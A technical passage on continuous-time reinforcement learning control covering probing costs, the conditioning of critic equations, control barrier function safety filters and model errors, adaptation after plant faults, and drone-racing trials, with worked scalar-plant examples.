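A long interval has drawbacks too. Finding the F-16's six critic weights with one-second intervals takes at least six seconds, and the old control law has to keep running until then. The state also decays during this time. On the scalar plant, the same 0.01 error gives a weight of 3.20 when a one-second interval begins three seconds into the run, because the state has already fallen to 0.05.

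The controller must also sample the cost often enough within the interval. If it measures the cost rate at the start of each 0.1-second step and holds that value for the whole step, the estimated weight is 2.76 even with perfect sensors. With 0.01-second steps, it is 2.525. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025), in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for noisy plants. If the controller draws a random action at each sampling time and holds it until the next, the estimated value has a bias proportional to the time step, provided that the dynamics are smooth enough.

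The practical answer is to sample quickly but learn over longer intervals. Wallace and Si used learning intervals of 6 seconds in the speed loop and 2 seconds in the faster flight-path loop when they applied their own methods to the hypersonic vehicle.

### Four continuous-time methods on two small plants

In their 2023 review, Wallace and Si tested four continuous-time methods: Vrabie and Lewis's integral reinforcement learning, Vamvoudakis and Lewis's synchronous policy iteration, Jiang and Jiang's robust adaptive dynamic programming (an off-policy method for nonlinear plants), and Bian and Jiang's value iteration. Only synchronous policy iteration evaluates the drift, so a missing model cannot explain every failure in the tests.

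The first plant has two state variables and a known optimal cost, $\tfrac12x_1^2+x_2^2+x_2^4$. Wallace and Si ran it from up to 80 starting states. Linearising the printed equations at the target state gives eigenvalues of $-0.75\pm0.66i$, so small disturbances die away without control, although Wallace and Si describe that state as unstable. Cubic terms in the drift can still make large disturbances grow. The second plant is a cart with an inverted pendulum.

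Three of the methods find their weights by solving linear equations, so Wallace and Si recorded the condition number of each set of equations. This is the ratio of the largest to the smallest change in the equations' left-hand sides that a weight change of a given size can produce. For example, the equations $w_1+w_2=2$ and $w_1+1.01w_2=2.01$ have a condition number of about 400 and the solution $(1, 1)$. Changing 2.01 to 2.02, an error of half a per cent, moves the solution to $(0, 2)$.

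| Test | Critic functions | Integral reinforcement learning | Robust adaptive dynamic programming | Value iteration (worse of two matrices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state plant, exact basis | 3 | about $10^5$ | about 10 | about $10^6$ |
| One unnecessary function added | 4 | $5.6\times10^5$ | about 20 | $6.9\times10^6$ |
| Basis without $x_2^4$ | 7 | $5.8\times10^{11}$ | 155 | $1.1\times10^7$ |
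| Cart and pendulum | 10 | about $10^6$ | over $10^8$ | $5.2\times10^{13}$ |

With the exact basis, integral reinforcement learning found the weights to within $10^{-9}$ despite a condition number of $10^5$, which was possible because simulated readings are accurate to many digits. With a real sensor accurate to one part in a thousand, the worst-case error in the weights would be far larger than the weights themselves.

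The third test is the most realistic on this plant, because a designer seldom knows which functions the optimal cost contains. In this test, the integral learner's weights drifted for ten iterations and then diverged. The method allows no probing, and the state was almost at rest for the last third of the five-second run. Wallace and Si could not fix this by tuning. Shorter runs or more samples put the readings closer together and make the measured changes smaller, and the method needs at least seven samples to find seven weights. On the cart, the weights stopped stabilising the pendulum after two iterations.

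The off-policy method's equations were better conditioned on the first plant, but with the strongest probing signal its average weight error was 6.77, even with the exact basis and true weights of only 0.5, 1 and 1. Poor conditioning cannot be the cause, because the condition number was only about 10. Wallace and Si warn designers against exciting this method too strongly. In the third test, the weights converged to different values from different starting states. On the cart, the method never produced a stabilising controller. Value iteration diverged in both the third test and the cart test.

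Synchronous policy iteration also failed, even though it had exact formulas for the drift and input dynamics. In the third test, the state eventually diverged when the probing amplitude was above about 3.5, and the weights barely changed when it was smaller. On the cart, the weights barely changed at any amplitude the controller could withstand, and raising the learning rate a hundredfold did not help. Wallace and Si blame the squared divisor $(1+\sigma^\top\sigma)^2$, which Vamvoudakis introduced for the stability proof. When the regressor $\sigma$ has length 10, squaring the divisor makes each update 101 times smaller.

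They could not find settings that made the published actor law work, so they used a variant from the code for an earlier version of the algorithm. The variant pulls the actor's weights towards the critic's instead of towards zero. That would explain why the actor and critic weights ended up equal in Vamvoudakis's F-16 run, which the published law does not explain. The boundedness theorem does not cover the variant, so this part of the evaluation does not test the method as proved.

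Wallace and Si have competing methods, and some of their choices put the older ones at a disadvantage. Vrabie and Lewis had restarted the plant from random states to gather varied data for each update. Wallace and Si ruled this out because an operator usually cannot restart a running machine this way. That is a reasonable standard for online learning, but it is stricter than the one Vrabie and Lewis used in their original experiment.

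The cart result still counts against integral reinforcement learning, because learning turned a working controller into one that failed. Every method that needed an initial controller received one based on the Riccati solution for the linearised cart, and that controller already stabilised the pendulum.

### Why a good controller hides the plant

Wallace and Si attribute the suppression of probing noise on the hypersonic vehicle to a conflict between control and learning. Learning requires the noise, but the noise enters the plant at the same point as an input disturbance, so feedback suppresses both.

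On the scalar plant with a probe $d$ added to the command, the state obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(k-1)x + d.$$

A slow probe of amplitude $D$ moves the state by $D/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the controller's gain. The state moves by $D$ with a gain of 2, but only by $D/10$ with a gain of 11. The estimation error is roughly proportional to $1/(\text{state amplitude}\times\sqrt{\text{time}})$, so the controller with a gain of 11 needs about a hundred times as long to learn equally well from the same probe.

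Wallace and Si's remedy is to vary the reference $r$, which makes the command $-k(x-r)$. A slowly varying reference then moves the state by $k/(k-1)$ times the reference's amplitude, or 1.1 times at a gain of $k = 11$. As they point out, this is still algebraically the same as adding a probe of size $kr$ to the command $-kx$.

They also argue that strong suppression probably makes sufficient excitation impossible with reasonable control effort. That seems too pessimistic, because the net command needed for a given motion depends only on the plant. For the scalar plant it is $dx/dt - x$, so holding the state at 0.1 takes a command of −0.1 whatever the gain. A tight controller needs a larger added signal, but its own feedback cancels most of that signal before it reaches the actuator. The basic conflict between keeping the state still and learning from its motion remains.

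### What probing costs the operator

Excitation requires the plant's operator to move the state away from its target deliberately. Moving the scalar state slowly back and forth by 0.1 incurs an average cost of 0.01 per second, or 36 over an hour. A recovery from $x=1$ has a cost of 2.5 under gain 2 and 2.414 under the optimal gain, so learning the optimal gain saves 0.086 per recovery, and it takes about 420 recoveries to offset an hour of probing. If the initial gain were 1.2, each recovery would have a cost of 6.1, and about ten recoveries would be enough. Probing is therefore much more worthwhile when the initial controller is badly tuned than when it is already nearly optimal.

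For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the total cost of reaching a given accuracy is roughly the same whatever the probe's amplitude. Doubling the amplitude quadruples the cost per second but cuts the time needed to about a quarter. The choice of amplitude then depends on costs that the formula leaves out.

Probing the system to collect data can spoil output. Suppose the product can be sold only if it is made while the state is within 0.05 of the target. A slow sinusoidal probe that moves the state by 0.1 spoils two thirds of the output while it runs. A probe that moves the state by 0.05 spoils none, but takes four times as long to gather the same information. A factory might run the weaker probe during production, or the stronger one when the line is idle.

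Physical space can also limit how large the probing force can be. In Wallace and Si's cart simulation, the force had an amplitude of 5 newtons, nearly half the combined weight of the cart and pendulum. It moved the cart by about 3 metres and swung the pendulum by about 20 degrees. At amplitudes above about 7.5 newtons, the first controller could no longer keep the pendulum upright.

Wear depends on how far and how often the actuator moves. On the hypersonic vehicle, the main component of Wallace and Si's elevator probe had an amplitude of 10, apparently in degrees, and a period of 6 seconds, while level flight needs a deflection of only −0.39 degrees. Without the other components or the feedback's corrections, it would move the elevator through about 330 degrees in the 50 seconds of learning, which is negligible, but through 24,000 degrees in an hour.

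The sample-complexity gap matters because it can add hours of operation. If Tu and Recht's factor of $n$ applied in full to a machine with 12 state variables, ten minutes of test data for a fitted model would correspond to two hours for a model-free critic. But a known drift does not guarantee a short experiment. On the two-state plant, synchronous policy iteration needed 500 seconds to converge because it learns by small gradient steps along the live trajectory, while the off-policy method needed 10 seconds of data. With a model, though, those 500 seconds can be run in simulation.

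### Fitting a model also takes data

A handbook formula for the drift requires no plant time, but identifying the drift from data requires both plant time and excitation. Tu and Recht's bound for the fitted model contains the inverse of the state's covariance, so it grows when the inputs barely move the plant. Their model-based method also relied on random inputs without feedback, which is feasible only because their plants are stable. An unstable plant needs a controller running during the experiment, and that controller suppresses the probing signal used for identification, just as it suppresses the one used to train the critic.

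Sensor noise affects a fitted model too. From the two readings taken 0.01 seconds apart, an identifier would estimate the scalar plant's $a$ as 2.005 instead of 1. With that value, Kleinman's formula gives the gain of 2 a cost of about −500, as bad as the integral critic's estimate. The model still offers a safer way to use the same poor data, because the Riccati equation does not need a stabilising gain to start from. For $a = 2.005$ it returns a gain of 4.25, which stabilises the real plant at a cost 21 per cent above the optimum.

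Off-policy learners have some of the advantages usually associated with models. If the designer changes $Q$ or $R$, they can reuse a recording by recomputing the cost from the stored states and commands. The clearest remaining advantage of a model is that it can include physical knowledge. Svedlund and colleagues had to fit only four constants for their electric truck, because Newton's laws supplied the form of the equation. A generic critic has no comparable way to use the fact that air resistance grows with the square of speed.

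Svedlund and colleagues' method needed at least a hundred times fewer time steps than two well-known deep actor-critic algorithms on simulated vehicles, and it saved more energy. That factor doesn't cleanly measure the value of a model, because they were testing their own design, and it started with the right physics and a planner built for the task, while the actor-critics had to learn from a reward.

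Wallace and Si expect a good model to reduce the need for data and excitation, but warn that a poor one could cancel the benefit or make the controller worse. They found few systematic studies of that trade-off, and note that many papers assume a bound on the model error and illustrate the result on a small, handcrafted example.

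## Keeping the plant safe during and after learning

An operator can plan for some loss of performance from probing, but some limits must not be crossed even once. The experiment may end the first time a cart hits the end of its track or a reactor overheats. Minimising total cost does not prevent this, because a controller can briefly cross a limit and still have a low total cost.

### Hazards of learning on a live plant

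*Relaxed Actor-Critic with Convergence Guarantees for Continuous-Time Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2019) lists a stabilising initial control law among the assumptions of policy iteration. This requirement is physical as well as mathematical, because without control the scalar plant's state doubles every 0.69 seconds, regardless of which algorithm is collecting the data.

Probing is dangerous even when the first control law is good, because factories often run close to a limit, where output is highest. If $x$ must stay at or below 1 in the scalar plant and the set point is 0.95, a slow probe that moves the state by 0.1 crosses the limit in every cycle.

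A boundedness theorem like Vamvoudakis's does not guarantee that the state stays within a given safety limit. A state that swings out to 5 and then stays within 3 can satisfy the theorem while violating a limit of 1.

### Starting without a stabilising policy

Value iteration starts from a guess at the cost matrix instead of a control law. Bian and Jiang (2018), in *Continuous-Time Robust Dynamic Programming*, write the update as

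$$P_{k+1} = P_k + h_k\big(A^\top P_k + P_kA - P_kBR^{-1}B^\top P_k + Q\big),$$

where $h_k$ is a step size. The bracket is the left-hand side of the Riccati equation, so $P$ stops changing once it solves that equation. No step evaluates a control law, so the current gain does not have to stabilise anything.

On the scalar plant the update is $p_{k+1} = p_k + h(1+2p_k-p_k^2)$. Starting from zero with $h = 0.1$, the gain exceeds 1, the stability threshold, on the seventh step and comes within 1 per cent of the optimum on the 22nd. Kleinman's iteration needed three passes, but it had to start from a stabilising gain.

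If the step size $h$ is too large, the estimate may not converge. With $h = 1$, it jumps to 1 and then alternates between 3 and 1. With $h = 2$, it runs 0, 2, 4, −10 and diverges. Bian and Jiang therefore shrink the steps towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so the estimate can still move any distance. If the estimate leaves a chosen bound or stops being a valid cost, the algorithm resets it to the first guess and enlarges the bound.

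Bian and Jiang also give a version of value iteration that uses recorded data instead of $A$ and $B$. It needs sufficiently varied data and allows any bounded input during data collection. But a bounded input does not guarantee that an unstable plant stays bounded. With the command at zero, for example, the scalar state grows from 0.01 to 1 in 4.6 seconds. The calculations in value iteration don't require a stabilising policy, but an operator still has to restart the plant, stop recording in time or hold the plant steady by some other means.

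The operator should also avoid applying the intermediate gains, since the first six in the scalar example would let the state grow. *Stabilizing Value Iteration with and without Approximation Errors* (2014) shows that every intermediate policy is stabilising if value iteration starts from the true cost of an admissible policy. On the scalar plant, starting from 2.5, the cost of gain 2, makes the gain fall steadily towards 2.414, staying well above 1. But this requires knowing an admissible policy at the start, which value iteration was meant to avoid.

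Before using a gain learned from data, a designer would like to know whether it stabilises the plant. Wu and Zhu give a test that needs no model. For a candidate gain $K$ and any positive definite matrix $W$, it looks for a matrix $P$ satisfying

$$(A-BK)^\top P + P(A-BK) = -W.$$

By Lyapunov's theorem, $K$ stabilises the plant exactly when this equation has a positive definite solution $P$. As in off-policy policy iteration, $P$ and $B^\top P$ appear linearly in the equations for the recorded intervals, so least squares can find both without knowing $A$ or $B$. On the scalar plant with $W = 1$, the solution is $p = 1/\big(2(k-a)\big)$. The two short recordings used earlier give $p = 0.5$ for gain 2, which is stabilising, and $p = -1$ for gain 0.5, which is not. Checking the sign of $p$ would therefore have caught the failure that went undetected with Kleinman's formula.

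Wu and Zhu tried the test on a simulated batch reactor with two unstable modes. It rejected the gains from the first five horizons and accepted the gain from the sixth, which was 0.31 seconds long. The test has only 18 unknowns, but finding each candidate gain meant fitting 144 coefficients because the cost and gain vary over the horizon.

Wu and Zhu also compared three ways of finding a first gain for two masses joined by springs. Value iteration took 193 iterations to reach a certified gain, a method that gradually deforms an artificial plant into the real one took 101, and their own method took three. These counts exaggerate the difference, because value iteration's gains already stabilised the plant after one early reset, and the 193 iterations mostly reflect a stricter stopping test. The slowest motion also dies away about 30 times faster under value iteration's final gain than under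 Wu and Zhu's. The plant is easy to stabilise because the frictionless masses oscillate without diverging, so a little damping is enough.

### The control barrier function condition

A stabilising gain can still let the state exceed a particular limit. A safety filter can prevent this by checking each command before it reaches the plant. The most common kind uses a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces these functions back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s.

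The designer describes the safe set with a smooth function $h(x)$ that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Nagumo's theorem implies that the state cannot leave if $h$ never decreases at the boundary. A filter that acted only at the boundary would have to stop the plant abruptly, so the modern condition limits how fast $h$ may fall everywhere:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

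With this condition, $h$ falls no faster than $e^{-\gamma t}$ and never reaches zero. The constant $\gamma$ is the barrier rate, and a larger value lets the state approach the limit more quickly. (Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of $h$ on the right.) Expanding the left-hand side with the chain rule gives

$$\nabla h(x)^\top f(x) + \nabla h(x)^\top g(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\gamma h(x).$$

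This inequality contains both $f$ and $g$, so a filter built on it needs formulas for both, even if the actor and critic learned without them.

The filter picks the command closest to the actor's among those that satisfy the inequality, and sends it to the plant. Because the inequality is linear in $u$, finding this command is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve at every control step. With only one inequality, the solution has a closed formula. Ames and colleagues prove that the state then stays in the safe set if at every state some command satisfies the inequality, the gradient of $h$ is nonzero on the boundary, and the control law is smooth enough.

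A suitable command may not exist if the actuator is weak. Holding the scalar plant at $x = 1$ requires a command of −1. If the motor can reach only −0.8, no filter can enforce a limit of 1, and the designer must lower the limit to 0.8 at most. Calculating that lower limit also requires knowing the drift.

The input can also drop out of the inequality. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that wherever $\nabla h^\top g$ is zero, the drift alone has to satisfy the condition. For a pendulum with a limit $\theta_{\max}$ on its angle, this happens at every state, because torque changes the angular velocity first and the angle only later. High-order barrier functions apply the condition repeatedly until the input appears. For the pendulum, two rounds give

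$$\frac{u}{ml^2} \;\le\; \gamma^2(\theta_{\max}-\theta) - 2\gamma\omega - \frac{9.81}{l}\sin\theta.$$

The last term is gravity, so a filter with the wrong rod length allows the wrong torque.

### A filter with the wrong drift

For the scalar plant with the limit $x \le 1$, take $h = 1-x$ and a barrier rate of 1. The condition becomes

$$u \le 1-x-\hat a x,$$

where $\hat a$ is the drift coefficient in the filter's model. With the true value of 1, the filter permits $u$ up to $1-2x$. An actor that always pushes against the filter then produces $dx/dt = 1-x$, and the state approaches 1 without crossing it.

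If the designer assumes $\hat a = 0.5$ instead, the filter permits $u$ up to $1-1.5x$. The real plant still has $a = 1$, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + 1 - 1.5x = 1 - 0.5x,$$

and the state settles at $x = 2$, twice the limit. From zero, it crosses the limit after about 1.4 seconds. In the filter's model, the same command at $x = 2$ brings the state back towards the limit at one unit per second, so every command passes the check while the real state stays where it is.

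Ames and colleagues mention as a practical benefit that the controller drives the state back if noise or modelling errors push it out of the safe set. This is true of a passing disturbance but not of a permanent error in the drift. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows that the filter still protects the original set if the error vanishes at the boundary and is small enough outside. If the error persists at the boundary and is small enough, the state ends up in a larger set, which grows with the error. The scalar filter's error is $0.5x$, which is 0.5 at the limit, so it does not vanish there.

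With a correct model, a lower barrier rate makes the filter more cautious, because the state approaches the limit more slowly. With $\hat a = 0.5$, a lower rate makes the violation worse. The state settles at $\gamma/(\gamma-0.5)$, which is 5 per cent over the limit at $\gamma = 10$, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ it never settles and grows by half a unit per second. A high rate can make the plant unstable when there is a delay. At $\gamma = 10$ the filter acts near the limit like a feedback gain of 10.5, while the scalar plant with a delay of 0.2 seconds tolerates a gain of only about 7.2.

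A designer who can bound the model error can add a margin to the filter. If $a$ is within $\delta$ of 0.5, the filter requires $u \le 1-(1.5+\delta)x$ for positive $x$, which is safe for every plant in that range. The table shows where the state settles when each filter limits the actor's input.

| Filter | True $a = 0.5$ | True $a = 1$ | True $a = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 1 | 2 | Grows without limit |
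| Margin for an error of 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Margin for an error of 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |

With a margin of 0.5, the limit holds for the real plant, but the actor loses the top third of its operating range if the original estimate was right. A margin of 1 also protects against $a = 1.5$, but it reduces the range by a third for the real plant and by half for the milder plant.

The filter also affects learning. A critic that evaluates the actor's law from recorded motion assumes that the plant followed that law. When the filter replaces some of the commands, the recorded motion comes from a different law. Off-policy methods can correct for this if the recording includes the commands that reached the plant, but they cannot recover the probing that the filter removed. The filter removes the most probing near the limit.

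### Robust, adaptive and data-driven filters

Robust filters keep a fixed margin even as new data arrive. Adaptive filters estimate the unknown parameters and shrink the margin as the estimates improve. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, October 2026) combines the two approaches by giving the filter a bank of candidate models. At every step, each model predicts the latest measured state from the previous one, and the filter adds up that model's squared errors over a short window. The filter keeps every model whose total is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest, and the command must satisfy the barrier condition for all the models it keeps.

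The tolerance sets how many models the filter guards against, from only the best-fitting one at zero to the whole bank when the tolerance is large enough. At intermediate settings, the filter is appropriately conservative when the data are uninformative. For example, if the scalar plant is at rest at zero, models with $a$ at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 all predict the same motion. They fit equally well, so the filter keeps them all and applies the widest margin.

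In a drone simulation with abrupt wind reversals and an unknown payload, the filter kept the drone safe and let it reach its goal from every random starting point, as did a filter given the true dynamics. Adaptive and robust alternatives succeeded in 0 to 88 per cent of runs. A failed run was not necessarily unsafe, because an overcautious filter can also stop the drone short of its goal. AL-Sunni and colleagues ran banks of up to 250,000 models inside the control loop. They demonstrated the method on a small drone with a swinging payload and on a model race car on surfaces with different friction.

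The guarantee holds only if, at every step, the filter keeps at least one model whose barrier prediction does not overstate how safe the plant is, and a permitted command exists. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a sufficient tolerance exists, but the controller cannot calculate the smallest safe one, so they chose the tolerance by experiment. The condition is hardest to meet just after the plant changes, when most of the data in the window still comes from before the change.

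In *Model-Free Based Computations of Recursive Control Barrier Function*, Michel, de Castro and colleagues (2026) avoid an explicit model by estimating the unknown dynamics online and using the current estimate in the barrier condition. On the scalar plant, such a filter could subtract the command from the measured rate of change to find the drift's current effect, without separating $a$ from $x$. They illustrate the method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car must keep a safe distance from the one ahead.

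*Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (Shen, Kim and Sloth, 2025) relies on the velocity controller already built into a robot. If that controller follows velocity commands quickly, the filter can treat the robot as a plant with no drift. The filter's design still depends on the rate at which the controller removes velocity errors. Suppose the robot starts at rest at position zero, the limit is at 1, and the filter commands a velocity of $1-x$ at position $x$. If the controller removes velocity errors at a rate of 1 per second, the robot overshoots the limit by 16 per cent, but at 4 per second or more it does not overshoot. Manufacturers often don't supply this rate, so Shen and colleagues estimate it from data with a neural network and add a confidence bound for cases where the estimate fails. They tested the method on a UR5e robot arm.

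Some filters guarantee safety only with a stated probability. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) needs only quantiles of the disturbance, such as the level it stays below 99 per cent of the time, and can estimate them from data. Its tests are numerical. The period that such a guarantee covers matters because small risks at each step accumulate. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation reaches 50 per cent after 69 steps, which is less than a second at 100 steps per second.

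*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter in the form of a small quadratic program, whose constraints are learned with proximal policy optimisation instead of derived from a model. In numerical tests, it gave better safety than a conventional predictive filter and a plain neural network, and it intervened less. However, the filter learns partly by violating constraints and receiving a penalty, which is acceptable only in simulation. Training does not require knowledge of the system matrices $A$ and $B$, but certifying that the finished filter is safe does, because the certificate checks whether $Ax+Bu$ stays in the safe set for every permitted $x$.

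### Barrier states

A filter changes the action after the actor has chosen it, so the critic's estimate of cost may not account for the filter's interventions. Barrier states instead build the safety limit into the control problem. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* adds a state variable, $z$, based on a function such as $1/h(x)$ that grows without bound as the state approaches the limit. The cost penalises $z$ along with the other variables, and an ordinary actor-critic learns on the enlarged plant.

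This makes it possible to prove safety with a boundedness theorem. A bound on $x$ alone may be wider than the limit, but $x$ must be inside the safe set as long as $z$ is finite. The paper proves that the enlarged state stays bounded, so $z$ stays finite and $x$ stays in the safe set.

For the scalar limit, $1/(1-x)$ equals 10 at $x = 0.9$, and its rate of change is $(ax+u)/(1-x)^2$. An error of 0.5 in $a$ therefore changes the predicted rate by 45 per second at that state. But the input's effect on $z$ grows just as steeply, and the actor multiplies the critic's slope by that effect. If the critic assigns a higher cost to a larger $z$, the command pushing $x$ back grows without bound as $x$ approaches 1. In this idealised case, a wrong drift model leads to extra control effort but does not make the plant unsafe, whereas with the barrier filter the state settled at 2, above the limit of 1.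 The protection is weaker in practice because real actuators saturate and real controllers act only at intervals.

The paper's method is model-based. It assumes that $g$ and the form of the drift are known, and it estimates the drift's unknown coefficients by concurrent learning, using changes in the state over intervals instead of measured derivatives. The critic uses Bellman-error extrapolation. The safety guarantee covers only starting states for which the combined errors in the state, the coefficients and the actor and critic weights are small enough. A designer cannot compute that set exactly because the initial errors are unknown.

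In the only test, a simulated two-state plant with four unknown coefficients reached the origin while avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 0.5. An earlier controller by Cohen and colleagues, which uses a separate barrier function, left a wider gap around the obstacle. The paper presents the smaller gap as a sign of efficiency, but it also leaves less room for error. The violation rate remains unknown because the test was a single run from one starting point.

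### When the plant changes after deployment

Bearings wear, loads vary and actuators fail. Suppose a learner has reached the scalar plant's optimal gain, 2.414, and the drift coefficient then rises above its initial value of 1.

| New $a$ | Cost with the old gain | New optimal cost | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.598 | 2.587 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 3.73 | 3.30 | 13% |
| 2 | 8.24 | 4.24 | 95% |
| 2.5 | Infinite | 5.19 | Unstable |

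A learner with a fixed drift formula stays at 2.414 in every row, however long it runs. Its model is out of date, and so is the model in any filter that uses the same formula.

An identifier can follow a change in the plant, but old records in its memory may make its estimate lag. If a parameter rises from 1 to 1.5 and the memory holds equal numbers of records at $x = 1$ from before and after the rise, a least-squares fit gives 1.25. The barrier-state method replaces a stored record only if the new one raises the smallest eigenvalue of the data by a set factor. This rule keeps the records informative but ignores their age. If the old records came from large movements and the plant now moves little, they stay in the memory indefinitely. A designer who expects the plant to change has to add a way to discard old records.

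AL-Sunni and colleagues point out a related problem with standard robust adaptive filters, in which the set of possible parameters shrinks as measurements arrive and does not expand again when the plant changes. Their method uses a window that discards old errors after a fixed number of steps. A longer window averages out more noise but takes longer to respond to changes.

A learner that uses only data has no formula that can become outdated, but it can detect a change in the plant only if it is still learning and the plant moves enough to reveal the change. At $x = 0$ with no probing, a plant with $a = 1$ and one with $a = 2.5$ produce identical data. The learner can then fail to detect the change until a disturbance arrives, and by then the controller may already be unable to control the plant.

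Even with good data, policy iteration fails if the plant changes so much that the current law no longer stabilises it. At $a = 2$, the law still stabilises the plant. The first update raises the gain to 8.24, almost twice the new optimum, and later updates bring it down. At $a = 2.5$, the same calculation returns a cost of −39.8, which becomes the next gain and makes the plant far more unstable. Value iteration, using small steps and data from the changed plant, still rises from 2.414 towards the new optimum of 5.19. Its advantage at start-up therefore also helps after a fault, as long as something else controls the plant while it learns.

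Communication faults require a different kind of adaptation, because the plant itself has not changed. In *Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Aqabakee, Behnia and colleagues (2026) study a controller that randomly loses some of its sensor readings and commands. An identifier predicts the missing readings, and the critic evaluates each command by averaging over the cases where it arrives and where it is lost. For example, with gain 2, when the scalar state is 1, it falls at 1 per second if the command arrives and rises at 1 per second if it doesn't. If a fifth of commands are lost, the expected rate of change is −0.6 per second. They tested the design in simulation on two nonlinear plants and a power system. They call it model-free because nobody supplies the dynamics in advance, but it relies on a learned model whenever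 data are missing. On an unstable plant, an error in that model's prediction grows until the next reading.

### Monitoring, fallback and freezing

The prediction errors that AL-Sunni and colleagues use to rank models can also serve as an alarm, provided it leaves enough time to act. In the scalar example with the wrong filter, the state passes 0.5 after 0.58 seconds. At that point, the real rate of change exceeds the predicted one by 0.25 per second, and the state reaches the limit about 0.8 seconds later. Over a tenth of a second, the mismatch moves the state only about 0.03 from its predicted value, so with a sensor error of 0.01, distinguishing the mismatch from noise would take several readings.

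How often a filter intervenes is another possible warning, but a less direct one. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that the frequency also depends on how the designer built the filter and the barrier. A change in frequency under similar conditions is therefore more informative than the frequency itself. Intervention frequency can also miss the most serious error, because a filter whose $\hat a$ is too small intervenes less than it should.

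After an alarm, a fallback controller can take over, usually a simple law that engineers have tested in advance. It must work from whatever state the plant is in at the switch. If the command is limited to between −1 and 1, full braking can recover the scalar plant from any positive state below 1 when $a = 1$, but only from states below 0.67 when $a = 1.5$. The fault that triggers the switch can therefore shrink the region from which the fallback works. Engineers should set the switching threshold for the faulty plant, which again requires at least a bound on the drift. Göhrt and colleagues' method avoids a late switch by restricting the actor from the start to commands that meet a known controller's stability condition, but it also relies on a model.

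Freezing the weights once the controller works removes the risk of a bad update and the need for probing. Small changes in the plant give little reason to resume learning. If $a$ rises from 1 to 1.1, relearning the gain saves about 0.011 per recovery from $x = 1$, so it would take about 3,500 recoveries to make up for an hour of probing that moves the state by 0.1. If $a$ rises to 2, it takes about 22 recoveries.

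The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Wear develops over months, so an operator can freeze the controller and schedule a new learning session during maintenance. A fault that destabilises the plant may leave less than a second to respond, too little for most of the learners described so far. Lee and colleagues' integral Q-learning needed 6.3 seconds to converge even in a noise-free simulation. After such a fault, a fallback has to act first, and learning can resume once the plant is steady.

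Freezing can be partial. An off-policy learner can keep evaluating new gains from recorded data while the old gain controls the plant. Wu and Zhu's test can then reject any candidate that fails to stabilise the plant, if the test uses only data recorded after the change. With older data, it would certify the gain for the plant as it was before the change. The safety filter can also keep adapting while the actor is frozen, since AL-Sunni and colleagues' ranking of models does not depend on how the actor learned.

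## Trials on physical plants and tests made before training

With a model-free actor-critic, too, engineers usually train the actor in a simulator and freeze its weights before connecting it to real hardware. Such a trial tests the simulator as much as the algorithm, because the actor was trained only on simulated data.

### Racing drones

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as it can. Its motors run close to full power, which leaves little spare thrust for correcting mistakes, so model errors soon matter. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed at a 2016 autonomous drone competition was 0.6 metres per second. In 2022 a drone called Swift, whose control policy was trained with deep reinforcement learning, became the first to beat champion human pilots, flying at up to about 22 metres per second.

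The main alternative is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first command of the plan, and then plans again from the newly measured state. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with two controllers of this type. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, including when the drone should reach each point, and then uses MPC to follow that schedule. Contouring control follows a simpler path but sets the timing during the flight.

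All three controllers depended on the same simple model of the drone. The two predictive controllers used it during flight, and the learned controller was trained in a simulator built from it. Song and colleagues tested each controller on the simple model, on a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on the real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the percentage of successful runs.

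| Test plant | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | No successes | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No successes | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest on the simple model but by far the most reliable on all three plants. With the tracking controller, the real drone crashed immediately after takeoff because the plan needed full thrust throughout, which left no power to correct errors.

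Earlier researchers had made both predictive controllers more dependable on this track by slowing them down. With a lower thrust limit, trajectory tracking completed every run at 6.12 seconds a lap, and contouring control tuned by an expert averaged 5.8 seconds. The learned policy was 13 per cent faster than the first and 8 per cent faster than the second, but it failed in 15 per cent of runs.

Song and colleagues then built a drone with thrust up to 12 times its weight. A learned policy flew it for 15 laps without failure, reached 108 kilometres per hour, and kept control when an old battery lost much of its voltage. Their policy also beat three professional pilots in time trials, with help from a motion-capture system that measured the drone's position almost perfectly.

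Bahnam and colleagues could not use motion capture because the organisers of an April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi allowed each drone only one camera and its inertial sensors. The team trained a small network with proximal policy optimisation in a simplified simulator, using domain randomisation. The network sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone's fastest run of the two-lap course took 16.56 seconds, and the team won both the time trial and the knockout against human pilots.

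The race times are better evidence than the knockout wins, because none of the three human opponents recorded a finishing time against the drone. The drone did not record one in the final either. Two of the opponents finished other heats, with best times of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds.

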